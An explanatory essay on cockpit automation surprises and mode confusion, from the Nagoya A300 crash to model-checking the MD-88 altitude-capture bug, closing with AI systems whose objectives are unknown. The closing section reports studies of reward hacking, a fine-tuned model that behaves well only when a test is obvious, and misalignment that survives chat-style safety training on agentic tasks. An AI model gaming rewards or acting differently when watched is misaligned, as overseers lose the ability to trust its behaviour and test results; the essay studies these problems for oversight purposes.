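# Cockpit remedies for automation surprises, applied to AI systems whose objectives are unknown

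## Modes, automation surprises and aviation's four remedies

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. The term comes from research on airline cockpits, where pilots now spend much of a flight supervising computers that fly the aircraft. Aviation has worked on the problem for decades, mainly through four remedies: announcing what state the automation is in, displaying what it is doing, training the pilots, and formally checking whether the pilots' beliefs about the automation match its actual rules. Engineers devised all four for machines with written rules. People who build and oversee AI systems now worry about surprises from machines that may pursue an objective their makers did not intend and cannot state. It is unclear how much of the cockpit experience applies to such systems.

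### Modes, and how they change

A mode is a state in which an automated system follows a particular set of rules for responding to inputs. Caps lock is a mode because it changes which letter the same key produces. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) argued that every mode a designer adds to a cockpit gives the pilot more to learn and to keep track of. An earlier version of the paper, printed in their *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), describes an airliner in which pilots enter vertical speed and flight path angle through the same window, where 2,500 feet a minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. At 140 knots, a 2.5-degree descent is roughly 600 feet a minute, so a pilot who wants the angle but gets the speed descends about four times as fast as intended.

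That is a classic mode error, the kind psychologists first described in word processors, where the user does the right thing for one mode while the device is in another. A word processor changes mode only when its user acts, but flight automation also changes mode without a pilot's command. Sarter and Woods thought the older concept was too narrow because of these indirect mode changes. Some happen when the aircraft reaches a target the pilot programmed earlier, and others when the system intervenes to keep the aircraft out of an unsafe configuration. Still others happen when a pilot's action has a second effect that depends on the system's state at that moment.

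The 1990 crash at Bangalore involved a change of this last sort. As Sarter and Woods reconstruct it, the aircraft had come within 200 feet of an altitude the pilot had entered earlier, which put the system into a capture phase. Entering a lower altitude during capture switches the automation to "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft pitches down to hold its speed. The pilot entered a lower altitude, apparently without knowing that the capture had begun. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

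Such a pilot lacks mode awareness, which is knowledge of the automation's current and coming modes and of how it will behave in them. A pilot can know the name of the mode and still be wrong about what the aircraft will do next, because the pilot predicts its behavior from a mental model, meaning what an operator believes about how the system will respond. One can write down a mental model as a set of states and transitions, just as an engineer would describe the machine.

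Sarter and Woods tested both halves with twenty airline pilots in a part-task simulator, using a flight with events chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge. When the scenario forced an aborted takeoff, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was controlling the engines. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those said afterwards that he had just followed standard procedure. Later, air traffic control told the pilots to break off an approach to avoid a collision. Most knew only one of the several ways to leave approach mode, and fourteen mistook at least one unsuitable way for a suitable one. The scenario was deliberately hard and the sample small, so these results do not measure how often pilots make such errors on ordinary flights, but they show that qualified pilots had large gaps in their understanding of the automation.

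Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, take the term "automation surprise" from a 1997 chapter they wrote with Charles Billings. The term applies both when the automation acts and when it fails to act. In their account, what the crew expects the automation to do first diverges from what it will do, and the surprise comes later. Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, such as when it flies through an altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from their displays, and by then they may have little time left. Woods and Sarter found that the risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the crew's mental model has gaps, and feedback about present and future behaviour is weak.

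### What the flight mode annunciator shows

The flight mode annunciator (FMA) is the strip of the pilot's main display that names the active and armed autopilot modes. An armed mode takes over when its condition is met. *Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) shows a typical layout, with the engaged roll and pitch modes in green on the top line and the armed modes in white below. If the green line reads HDG and VS and the white line reads ALTS, the aircraft is holding a selected heading and climbing at a selected vertical speed, and it will capture the selected altitude when it gets there. ALTS then moves up to the green line without anyone touching a control.

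A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. Many displays draw a box around a new mode label for a few seconds, but pilots often miss the change.

An FMA label identifies the rule the automation is following, but the pilot has to work out the consequences. VS means that the autopilot is holding a vertical speed. It doesn't indicate that doing so can stall the aircraft. In 1979, an Aeromexico DC-10 over Luxembourg stalled in a vertical speed mode because its autopilot kept raising the nose to hold a rate of climb that the engines could no longer sustain at that altitude.

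### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

China Airlines Flight 140 did more than any other accident to make mode confusion a public concern. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the 100-second accident from the flight recorders in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The Airbus A300, flying from Taipei with 271 people aboard, was approaching Nagoya at night with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally tripped the go-around lever, which is used to abandon a landing. The lever sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as fingers gripping the knob. The thrust rose, the aircraft levelled off above its glide path, and the flight mode annunciator (FMA) changed to GO AROUND.

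The captain saw it within seconds and told the first officer to "disengage it". Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, but the commission could not establish which pilot. Its best guess is that the crew wanted the automation to return the plane to the glide path in LAND mode. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots engaged in that mode instead.

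On the A300, the control wheel moves the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The whole horizontal stabilizer, which has about three times the area of the elevators, also pivots to trim the aircraft so that nobody has to hold the wheel. The first officer pushed the wheel forward to descend. In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms would have disconnected the autopilot. In go-around mode, it overrode only the autopilot's control of the elevators, and the autopilot kept trimming the stabilizer for a climb. Over about 18 seconds, the stabilizer moved from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit. The harder the first officer pushed, the further out of trim the aircraft went, but for a while the opposing inputs cancelled out, which hid the problem.

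The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode. To end that mode, the pilot had to select both a different lateral mode and a different vertical mode. Pressing the LAND button could not end it, and the commission inferred that the crew tried only LAND. The first officer pressed the electric trim switch three times, but it does not work while an autopilot is engaged. He disconnected the autopilots forty-four seconds after the slip, but the stabilizer did not move, and he said, "Sir, I still cannot push it down."

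As the aircraft slowed, a stall protection function called alpha floor added thrust. The A300's engines hang under the wings, so the extra thrust pitched the nose up further. The captain took over and pushed the wheel to its forward stop, but the aircraft climbed anyway. He then began a deliberate go-around, which added still more thrust. The nose rose to about 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled at around 1,730 feet and fell beside the runway, killing 264 people.

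In a narrow sense, the captain was aware of the mode, because the display was correct and he read it aloud. But he did not know how to get out of the mode, and neither pilot seems to have understood what pushing against the autopilot would do. The commission thought the captain's years on the Boeing 747 might have taught him that a pilot can overpower the autopilot by hand. If so, he was relying on a mental model that was correct for the 747 but lethal in this aircraft.

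The FMA could also mislead a pilot who trusted it on this point. If a pilot in go-around mode selected only a new vertical mode, the words GO AROUND disappeared from the display although part of the function was still running, and the operating manual did not mention this. As far as the commission could tell, this did not happen at Nagoya.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission listed twelve contributing factors, including the design of the lever, the lack of any active warning about the trim, unclear passages in the manual and a modification that nobody had installed. FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R*, a summary by the US aviation regulator, understates the breadth of the investigation by describing it as focused mainly on crew error. Woods and Sarter would object to the choice between pilot and machine, since they see such accidents as failures of coordination between the two.

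### Four remedies for four faults

Announcing the mode gives pilots information they might otherwise miss, mainly through the flight mode annunciator (FMA). Regulators and airlines have tried to make pilots notice what it displays. The FAA recommends a cue such as a flashing box for about ten seconds when an armed mode engages. The Air Transport Association, the US airlines' trade body, urged pilots to scan the FMA deliberately, and not just after pressing a button, because many mode changes happen without a button press. After the Nagoya crash, the investigating commission told China Airlines to enforce standard callouts, in which one pilot says a mode change aloud and the other confirms it. The captain's warnings on that flight were similar to callouts, but they did not help because the problem was not missing information.

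Part of the problem was poor feedback, which displaying the automation's behaviour is meant to fix. The A300 had stabilizer position indicators and trim wheels that turned with the stabilizer, but they were on the centre pedestal, outside the pilots' normal view, in a dark cockpit. Airbus had originally designed a sound, the "whooler", to warn of stabilizer motion in both automatic and manual flight. The British authorities asked for less of it during automatic landings, and Airbus silenced it whenever the autopilot was in command. The US National Transportation Safety Board later asked for an alert that works whatever the source of the trim command. Sarter and Woods had wanted to go further, with displays that trace what the automation has done and project what it will do next. They conceded that such projections are hard to build, since the automation's behaviour depends on future events.

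Training is the remedy for faulty knowledge, and airlines probably turn to it most readily because it doesn't require changing the aircraft. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission wanted more practice in rare operations, such as mode changes and manual overrides, that crews almost never perform on regular flights. But some pilots in the simulator study mishandled the aborted takeoff and then correctly described the relevant mode settings in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but could not use it in time. The source material can also be unclear. The A300 manual warned against fighting the autopilot and also presented the override as a protection against a misbehaving autopilot, but gave no way to tell the two situations apart. The commission doubted that routine training could prepare a crew for such an emergency, and asked for a review of the design.

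The fourth remedy, formal comparison, addresses faulty design. An analyst writes a specification of what the automation does in each state, complete enough to check against, and describes the pilot's mental model in the same notation. A program then searches for sequences of events after which the two differ. At Nagoya, the pilot's model was that a hard push on the wheel would always give him control, but the specification made exceptions for the land and go-around modes. A program can find such exceptions before pilots encounter them in flight. The best-known worked case concerns a missed altitude on the McDonnell Douglas MD-88. The method can also find problems without a model of the pilot. Rosenkrans reports that a team from NASA and the avionics maker Rockwell Collins analysed a simplified regional-jet system and found hidden modes and pilot inputs that the system ignored.

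A known fault can remain in service after the manufacturer offers a fix. Airbus knew of three earlier incidents, in 1985, 1989 and 1991, in which pilots had pushed against the autopilot and driven the stabilizer out of trim. In June 1993 it offered a modification that made a 15-kilogram push disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus graded the change "recommended", and China Airlines decided to delay it until the computers needed repair for other reasons. The commission concluded that the modification would have prevented Flight 140's abnormal trim.

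### A different kind of gap

Throughout the Nagoya accident, the autopilot did what its designers had specified. The crew's beliefs about it were wrong, and the investigators could identify exactly where by comparing those beliefs with the written specification.

With an AI system, the gap may instead lie between the intended objective, which is what the developers want the system to pursue, and the true objective, which is what its behaviour is in fact directed at, so far as there is such a thing. A system is misaligned when it has a true objective that differs from the intended one. For example, developers who want working software might train a programming assistant by rewarding code that passes a set of tests. They might get a system directed at passing tests by whatever route, which would usually look the same as one directed at writing working software. No manual would contain the true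 objective, because nobody wrote it, so the developers would be in the same position as the crew.

Whether a mode display or a training course would help people use AI systems depends partly on whether the assumptions behind these remedies also hold for AI systems. An FMA works only if someone can list the modes and connect each label to the state it names. Training needs a correct account of the system to teach, and formal comparison needs a specification. The remedies also assume that the machine behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching. In the Nagoya accident, no one had to consider whether the autopilot would have trimmed the tail differently if the captain had been looking at it.

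## Comparing the operator's model with a known specification

An analyst needs a written version of both the pilot's beliefs and the autopilot's rules to compare them. Engineers have already written the rules, and an analyst can usually guess the beliefs well enough to learn something from the comparison. The missed altitude on the MD-88 is a small enough example to work through completely.

### The climb through 5,000 feet

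In a NASA study, twenty-two airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. The study recorded five kinds of altitude deviation, in which the aircraft did not level off where it should have. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) bases its analysis on one of them, which Everett Palmer of NASA had described. Rushby first presented the work in 1999.

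The crew had abandoned an approach and levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain dialled 5,000 into the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, the function that levels the aircraft off at the selected height. He set a climb of about 2,000 feet a minute in vertical speed mode. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button so that the autopilot would climb at whatever rate held the selected airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched itself to ALT CAP, a mode that flies a gentle curve into level flight. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute, and the autopilot went back to vertical speed mode. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet still climbing at that rate. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said. He pressed the altitude hold button, and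 the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The capture had armed, but the autopilot disarms it on entering ALT CAP, because ALT CAP will then level the aircraft by itself. A pilot who selects a climb mode at that point also cancels the level-off, and nothing is left to stop the climb. A few seconds earlier, the same turn of the wheel would only have changed how fast the aircraft reached 5,000 feet. The only sign of the difference was that the display's armed-mode window went from ALT to blank a tenth of a second before the captain moved the wheel. Pilots call this kind of overshoot an altitude bust, and it can take an aircraft into airspace that a controller has assigned to another aircraft. Palmer named this one the "kill-the-capture" bust.

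### The autopilot and the pilot as two machines

A finite state machine lists the states a system can be in and the rules for how each event moves it from one to another. Rushby described the autopilot with two variables. The pitch mode, *p*, has four values: VERT SPD (hold a vertical speed), IAS (hold an airspeed), ALT CAP (curve into level flight) and ALT HLD (hold the present altitude). The other variable, *a*, is true when the capture is armed. Rushby left out the dials, the climb rates and the altitude itself, and used one event for coming near the selected altitude and another for reaching it.

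The pilot's machine is simpler. Rushby supposed a pilot who thinks that the pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs and the capture determines whether the climb has a limit. This pilot expects an armed capture to stay armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot cancels it. A single variable, *b*, can represent this belief, and is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to level off at that altitude. The table shows how each event affects both machines, with arming simplified to a button that switches the capture on and off.

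| Event | Effect on the autopilot | Effect on the pilot's expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot selects VERT SPD, IAS or ALT HLD | *p* changes to that mode | None |
| Pilot presses the capture button | *a* flips | *b* flips |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | If *a* is true, *p* becomes ALT CAP and *a* becomes false | None |
| Aircraft reaches the altitude | If *a* is true or *p* is ALT CAP, *p* becomes ALT HLD and *a* becomes false | *b* becomes false |

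The pilot's machine has no ALT CAP. That is not necessarily a fault, because a good mental model leaves out whatever a pilot can safely ignore. A pilot might know all about ALT CAP and regard it as the autopilot's way of carrying out the capture. Trouble arises only if the pilot expects a level-off when the autopilot is not set to perform one, or the reverse. The autopilot is set to level off when the capture is armed or when ALT CAP is already flying the curve. The two machines therefore agree as long as this condition, called an invariant, holds in every state:

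*b* = (*a* or *p* = ALT CAP)

Rushby gave the rules and the invariant to Murphi, a program from David Dill's group at Stanford. Murphi starts at the initial state and applies every rule that can apply, then does the same from each new state it reaches. It stops when it has covered all the reachable states or found one that breaks the invariant. This exhaustive search is called model checking. Murphi took 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz desktop computer to produce the following error trace.

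| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Pilot expects a level-off? | Autopilot set to level off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | VERT SPD | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms the capture | VERT SPD | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft comes near the altitude | ALT CAP | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects VERT SPD | VERT SPD | No | **Yes** | **No** |

This is the captain's climb without the steps that had nothing to do with the problem, such as his use of the IAS button. Once the aircraft nears the altitude, the invariant holds only because the pitch mode is ALT CAP, and the pilot can change the pitch mode.

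In *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999) show the same conflict with diagrams. They merge the autopilot's "capture armed" and "ALT CAP" states into one, because the pilot thinks of both as an active capture. Selecting vertical speed during an active capture leaves the capture active in the pilot's diagram, but can have either of two results in the merged autopilot diagram. The pilot's diagram gives no way to tell which result will occur.

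### Repairing the design

Leveson and Palmer (1997), in *Designing automation to reduce operator errors*, had modelled the autopilot's behaviour and searched the model for features that lead operators into mistakes. They found the kill-the-capture problem by hand. To fix it, they proposed treating ALT CAP as just a way of flying the last part of the climb and keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude. Rushby translated this into two changes to his rules. Reaching the altitude switches the autopilot to ALT HLD whenever the capture is armed, and the capture disarms when ALT HLD begins instead of when ALT CAP begins.

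Murphi found a new error in the repaired design that occurs after only two events. The pilot arms the capture and then presses ALT HLD, perhaps to pause the climb. The autopilot disarms the capture, because entering ALT HLD now always disarms it, but the pilot still expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. If the pilot then resumes the climb, the aircraft will fly through that altitude. Leveson and Palmer's own specification has this flaw. They did not report it, although they had warned that their repair might conflict with other things the autopilot was supposed to do.

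Rushby thought several behaviours would be reasonable here and did not know which one a real aircraft has. He chose to have ALT HLD suspend the capture without disarming it, so the capture takes effect again when the pilot selects a climb mode. Murphi then found a third trace. The pilot arms the capture, the aircraft nears the altitude and enters ALT CAP, and the pilot presses the capture button again to cancel. This disarms the capture, but the autopilot stays in ALT CAP and keeps levelling the aircraft off, while the pilot thinks the capture is off. In the unrepaired design, the same press caused a different problem, because ALT CAP had already disarmed the capture and the press would arm it again.

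Rushby saw no obviously best solution and made the capture button do nothing during ALT CAP. Murphi then searched the whole model and found no error, reaching 7 states and firing rules 41 times. The seven states are the three other pitch modes, each with the capture armed or not, plus ALT CAP, which now occurs only with the capture armed. Five of the six rules can fire in every state, and the sixth, for the capture button, can fire in the six states outside ALT CAP, so the total is 5 × 7 + 6 = 41.

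However, this success depends on the extra assumption that the pilot knows the button does nothing in ALT CAP, a mode that the original mental model did not include. Rushby disabled the button by blocking the whole event, so pressing it in that mode changes neither the autopilot nor the modelled pilot's expectation. A real pilot who pressed it and thought the capture was off would still be surprised.

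### A pilot who forgets

The pilot in these runs is assumed to have a perfect memory. Rushby removed this assumption by adding a rule called "whoops", which can fire at any moment and flips the pilot's expectation to the wrong value. With the rule added, Murphi found many errors, as expected.

Rushby then supposed that the cockpit has a light that is on exactly when the capture is armed. Before each action, the pilot looks at the light and updates their belief to match it. The pilot can still be wrong between actions, so he checked for agreement only after each of the pilot's actions, when the pilot needs to know what the action has done. Murphi found no errors. Together with the earlier runs, this shows that the final design passes the check for a pilot who never forgets and for a forgetful pilot who always follows the light. The runs don't show this for a pilot who forgets and sometimes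 skips the light.

The modelled pilot also reads the light and acts in a single step, which a real pilot cannot do. According to a slide titled *Palmer's Kill the Capture Event*, the pilot looked at the altimeter, the vertical speed indicator and the flight mode annunciator (FMA) before reaching for the wheel, and the mode changed while he was reaching. His reading of the display was therefore out of date by the time he touched the wheel.

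The model treats looking and acting as a single event, which limits what the light test can establish. The captain's sequence passes the test even on the unrepaired autopilot, because a pilot who reads the light at the exact instant of turning the wheel sees that the capture is off and correctly expects no level-off. Yet the aircraft's display already had the equivalent of that light in its window for armed modes, and the captain still went through 5,000 feet. To represent what happened to him, the model would have to separate looking from acting and allow time between them for the mode to change.

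### Why search exhaustively?

A simulator trial exposes this surprise only if a pilot happens to select a climb mode during the short ALT CAP phase. Twenty-two crews can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences, and the trial can't show how many other traps remain. Model checking tries every sequence, but with a much cruder model of the pilot. Rushby defended this approach by citing hardware and protocol design, where complete searches of simplified models generally find more faults than partial tests of the real system. His models had at most 14 states, while model checkers already handled tens of millions routinely. Still, he offered the method as an addition to trials with human pilots, who behave more like line pilots than a few lines of code do.

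Simplifying the aircraft is fairly safe. Nothing in Rushby's rules prevents the aircraft from reaching an altitude before it comes near it. The model therefore allows more sequences than physics does, and if none of them breaks the invariant, no physically possible sequence will either. The cost is an occasional false alarm, which the analyst can remove by adding detail. (The argument works for conditions that must never fail. It does not work for promises that something will eventually happen.)

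Simplifying the model of the pilot is riskier. Rushby acknowledged that his approach cannot find problems caused by difficulty recalling the right mental model or by excessive demands on attention, and these problems are important. In Sarter and Woods's study, some pilots mishandled the aborted takeoff but could describe the mode settings afterwards. Their beliefs matched the specification on that point, so a formal comparison would have found nothing wrong.

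The model also doesn't represent any particular pilot. Palmer (1999), in *Murphi busts an altitude*, traces pilots' expectations to both training and operations, so they will vary between pilots. Rushby and colleagues preferred a generic model, which an analyst can take from training material or from a simple requirement, such as that a button should work as a toggle. A design that surprises even a reasonable generic pilot needs attention, whatever individual pilots believe.

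Rushby also suggested running a generic mental model for one aircraft, such as the A320, against the specification of another, such as the A340, to find what conversion training should stress. If the Nagoya captain did bring his idea of the autopilot from the Boeing 747, a check like this could have identified the difference between the two autopilots in advance. Rushby also proposed measuring how hard a system is to operate by the size of the simplest mental model that can keep track of it.

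### Looking for error-prone features

Nancy Leveson's group began with the machine's design instead of the pilot's beliefs. In *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues list six features that can lead to mode confusion: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of feedback, limits on the operator's authority and unintended side effects. An analyst searches a specification for these features. The switch to ALT CAP is an indirect mode change, and Leveson and Palmer found the kill-the-capture problem through this kind of search.

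Rodriguez and colleagues tried the approach on the descent logic of a flight management system loosely based on the MD-11's. In one situation, the aircraft exceeds a speed limit while still 750 feet above the altitude where the limit applies. The automation levels off, then resumes the descent once the aircraft is three knots below the limit. The pilot gets a message about the speed, but the flight mode annunciator (FMA) does not change, so the pilot has no direct sign of the mode change. They also found two messages that look alike but need different responses. "ADD DRAG" requires the pilot to use the speed brakes, while "REDUCE DRAG" requires no action because the automation will add thrust if the speed keeps falling.

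The list does not by itself require a theory of what the pilot believes. But Leveson and Palmer's study had already persuaded the group that a formal specification of the software was not enough to identify this kind of error, and that they also needed a simple model of how the user sees the software. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore also compared what a pilot's guide would lead a pilot to expect with the automation's specification, and found an ambiguity about when the cruise phase ends and the descent begins.

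Computers can also search for such features. Luettgen and Carreno describe a project that expressed inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes and ignored crew inputs as formal properties of a flight guidance system. Byrnes and Sturton (2019), in *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, checked the international standard for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. They found 23 mode transitions at which two systems built to the standard could behave differently, and traced them to three ambiguities in the text. They also searched for transitions that broke at least one rule about communicating the system's state to the driver, and found 52. They point out that some ambiguity is useful and that a car that reported everything would overload the driver, so these 52 transitions are not necessarily all hazards.

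More recently, Leveson has also approached mode confusion through a broader hazard analysis. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023), which she co-wrote, describes a method that covers organisations and safety culture as well as people and software.

### When the display is insufficient

A pilot can understand the automation perfectly and still be unable to predict what it will do, if that depends on a fact the display does not show. Degani and Heymann, in *Pilot-Autopilot Interaction*, found this problem behind an incident that a crew had reported to NASA. The aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet and had passed 26,500 when a controller told the crew to descend to 24,000. The first officer entered 24,000, but the autopilot was already in its capture mode. The aircraft kept climbing at about 300 feet a minute,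 too slowly for either pilot to notice. At 28,500 feet the controller asked for their altitude.

Whether this autopilot captures a newly entered altitude depends on where capture mode began. Suppose an aircraft climbing from 5,000 to 9,000 feet enters capture mode at 7,000, and at 8,500 the pilot enters a lower altitude. If the new altitude is 8,000 feet, above where capture mode began, the aircraft descends and captures it. If it is 6,000, below where capture mode began, the aircraft does not capture it and climbs indefinitely. (On the aircraft that crashed at Bangalore, entering a lower altitude during capture instead caused an idle-power descent.) Degani and Heymann report that pilots did not know about this condition because neither the manual nor ground school covered it.

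Even if airlines taught every pilot the rule, a pilot would need to know the altitude at which the capture started to use it. That altitude varies with the climb rate and acceleration, and the display never shows it. The pilot would have to notice the automatic mode change as it happened, read the altitude at that moment and remember it. Degani and Heymann concluded that training could not solve the problem. The manufacturer would have to change the display or the autopilot.

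Their general test covers the task, the pilot's model and the display together. If the same action can have different results, and the difference matters for the task, the pilot has to know what the result depends on and be able to see that information. If the difference doesn't matter, the display can omit the information. This gives a designer a basis for choosing what to show, unlike a general demand for more feedback.

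### A definition of mode confusion

Rushby's invariant requires the pilot's expectation and the autopilot's state to match exactly. Bredereke and Lankenau consider this too strict in *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (2004). A caller who dials a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, without knowing which, so neither is a surprise. The caller would be surprised if their own phone started to ring or if nothing happened.

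They made this precise with a relation called failures refinement. A trace is a sequence of events that a system can go through. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse to perform next. Write *M* for the behaviour the user expects and *R* for the real behaviour as the user perceives it. Then *R* refines *M* when

traces(*R*) ⊆ traces(*M*) and failures(*R*) ⊆ failures(*M*).

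The first part means that the machine never does anything the user had ruled out, and the second that it never refuses to do something the user was counting on. On their definition, a mode confusion exists when the relation does not hold for the parts of *R* and *M* that matter for safety. The definition allows the user to be uncertain, but a user who knows that the machine might be in any of several modes has to keep track of what it would do next in each, and this quickly becomes too much.

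Their definition leads to four causes of mode confusion. The user may have wrong knowledge of the machine, may make a mistake in reducing that knowledge to what matters for safety, may miss or misperceive an event, or may make a slip in applying a correct model, such as forgetting the current mode. "Oops, it didn't arm" fits more than one of these. The captain may not have known that ALT CAP disarms the capture, or he may have known but missed the change. Training might help with missing knowledge, but it would do little about a missed change when the timing is a matter of a tenth of a second.

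Bredereke and Lankenau also discuss an objection from Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson, who argued that pilots selectively notice whatever confirms the mode they already have in mind. Bredereke and Lankenau classify this as missing an event for psychological reasons, but classifying the problem does not enable a model checker to find it. In their earlier paper, *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (2002), they had left that check to psychologists.

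*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* applies the definition to Rolland, a robotic wheelchair that steers around obstacles while its user holds a joystick. The wheelchair switches to obstacle avoidance without a command from the user, who may not notice the change. A user who kept the joystick still would come out of the manoeuvre heading the wrong way, so the wheelchair steers back to its original heading by itself. The researchers used automated analysis to find several mode confusion problems, which they then resolved. According to Bredereke's slides for a talk of the same title, they got the mental model by interviewing a user and the machine's rules by working backwards from its C++ code.

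### What the method takes as given

These comparisons need an agreed list of events. Bredereke and Lankenau consider such agreement safe to assume in a cockpit, where pilots and designers do not dispute whether pressing a button or lighting a sign is relevant to flying. They also assume that the user's mental model does not change over time, which they call rather strong, since people learn and forget.

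Someone also has to decide what the machine should do. A disagreement found with Murphi does not show whether to change the autopilot or the pilot's beliefs. For ALT HLD, Rushby picked the behaviour consistent with the pilot's model and with his own earlier rules for the autopilot. Degani and Heymann set the question aside by treating the machine's behaviour and the pilot's task as "given, valid, and correct".

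Even for these autopilots, the real behaviour was not always known. Rushby wrote that he had "no idea whether the specification being developed here accurately represents the real" DC-9 or MD-88 autopilot, since he only wanted to explain the method. Rodriguez and colleagues made up much of their flight management system because they did not know the real design. Rushby's 7-state result therefore applies to his own rules, not necessarily to the real autopilots. The trace that ends with the aircraft climbing through its altitude has independent support, because a crew in a simulator did the same thing, but the two traces that came from the repairs do not.

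Someone with the manufacturer's documents for an autopilot could check whether the operator's model of it is correct. If the documents are missing, an analyst can recover the rules from the code, as the Bremen researchers did with the wheelchair, because the code is a complete set of written rules. Researchers who want a state machine for an AI agent have to infer it from records of the agent's actions.

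## What it means for an AI system's objective to be unknown

Four sources show what an autopilot is for, and they nearly always agree. The first is the designers' intention, such as levelling the aircraft off at the altitude the pilot selected. The second is the specification they write from that intention, which sets out what each mode does and what ends it. The third is the mechanism, meaning the software and motors that move the control surfaces. The fourth is what the operator learns from the manual, the training course and the FMA.

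The surprises at Nagoya and on the MD-88 came from narrow gaps among these four. An engineer could find either gap by comparing the right documents, because people had written the rules before the aircraft flew.

The gaps can be much wider in a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its developers write a document describing their intended objective and how they want the model to behave, but they don't write its mechanism, a network of billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the model's outputs score well on a reward signal, a rule for grading outputs. The process can end with any set of weights that scores well, regardless of how the model would behave on other tasks. Users learn about the resulting model from the product's interface, the system card (a document about a new model's tests and limits) and the model's outputs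 about itself.

### Four ways for an objective to be unknown

Sometimes the developer knows what an AI system's objective is, but the user does not. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported criticism of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. When a request concerned cutting-edge AI development, such as infrastructure for training large models, the model gave a deliberately weakened answer. The system card described this intervention as "not visible to the user", although requests about biology or cybersecurity led to a visible notice and a less powerful model. A user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the question was too hard or Anthropic had limited the reply. Similarly, Boeing left MCAS, a function that could push the plane's nose down, out of the 737 MAX pilots' manual.

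In cockpit terms this is an unannounced mode, and an announcement would fix it, because people at the company know the rule. Anthropic's current help page lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among the requests that its safeguards block. The safeguards also check files and search results that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. That is an indirect mode change, like the ones Sarter and Woods described in cockpits. Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of ChatGPT explaining that the system may switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation and will name the active model "when asked". This only partly announces the change, because a user has to suspect it before asking.

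In other cases nobody knows the system's objective, although its behaviour is in plain view. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. In November 2025, after users complained about the tone of GPT-5.1, staff counted certain words and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since that model's launch. The rise did not look alarming, but some months later they noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". They then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without the creature words. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit had also spread to answers without the Nerdy setting, where that reward had never applied.

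A taste for goblins is a habit and hardly an objective, but it is a harmless example of the relevant pattern. A reward pushed the model towards something no one intended. The result was visible in every affected answer, yet the company needed months to find the cause. By then, GPT-5.5 had started training, and it had the habit too.

A concealed objective is harder to find because the system acts to keep its overseers from discovering it. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) demonstrated on a small scale how this could defeat a test. Ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, produced a version of the language model Llama-3.2-3B that complied perfectly when a prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation but behaved differently when the prompt only implied one. Santos-Grueiro calls the construction "Chameleon" and does not claim that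 the model intends to deceive anyone. The experiment shows that such a model can exist and is easy to make, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

An AI system may have no single objective to find, because behaviour varies with context. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 Anthropic study of models that had learned reward hacking, which means scoring well in training without doing the task as intended. The models had also become misaligned in other ways. After Anthropic gave them safety training on chat-like prompts, the misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests. But up to 70% of the earlier effect remained on some agentic tests, in which a model carries out tasks instead of just answering. Testing only the chat behaviour would have missed this remaining misalignment.

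Dubiński and colleagues produced the same split in smaller experiments. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed examples of insecure computer code into harmless conversations. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o looked almost entirely aligned on the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a prompt asked for them as a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data. The researchers call this a toy setting, but the misalignment extended beyond fish and code.

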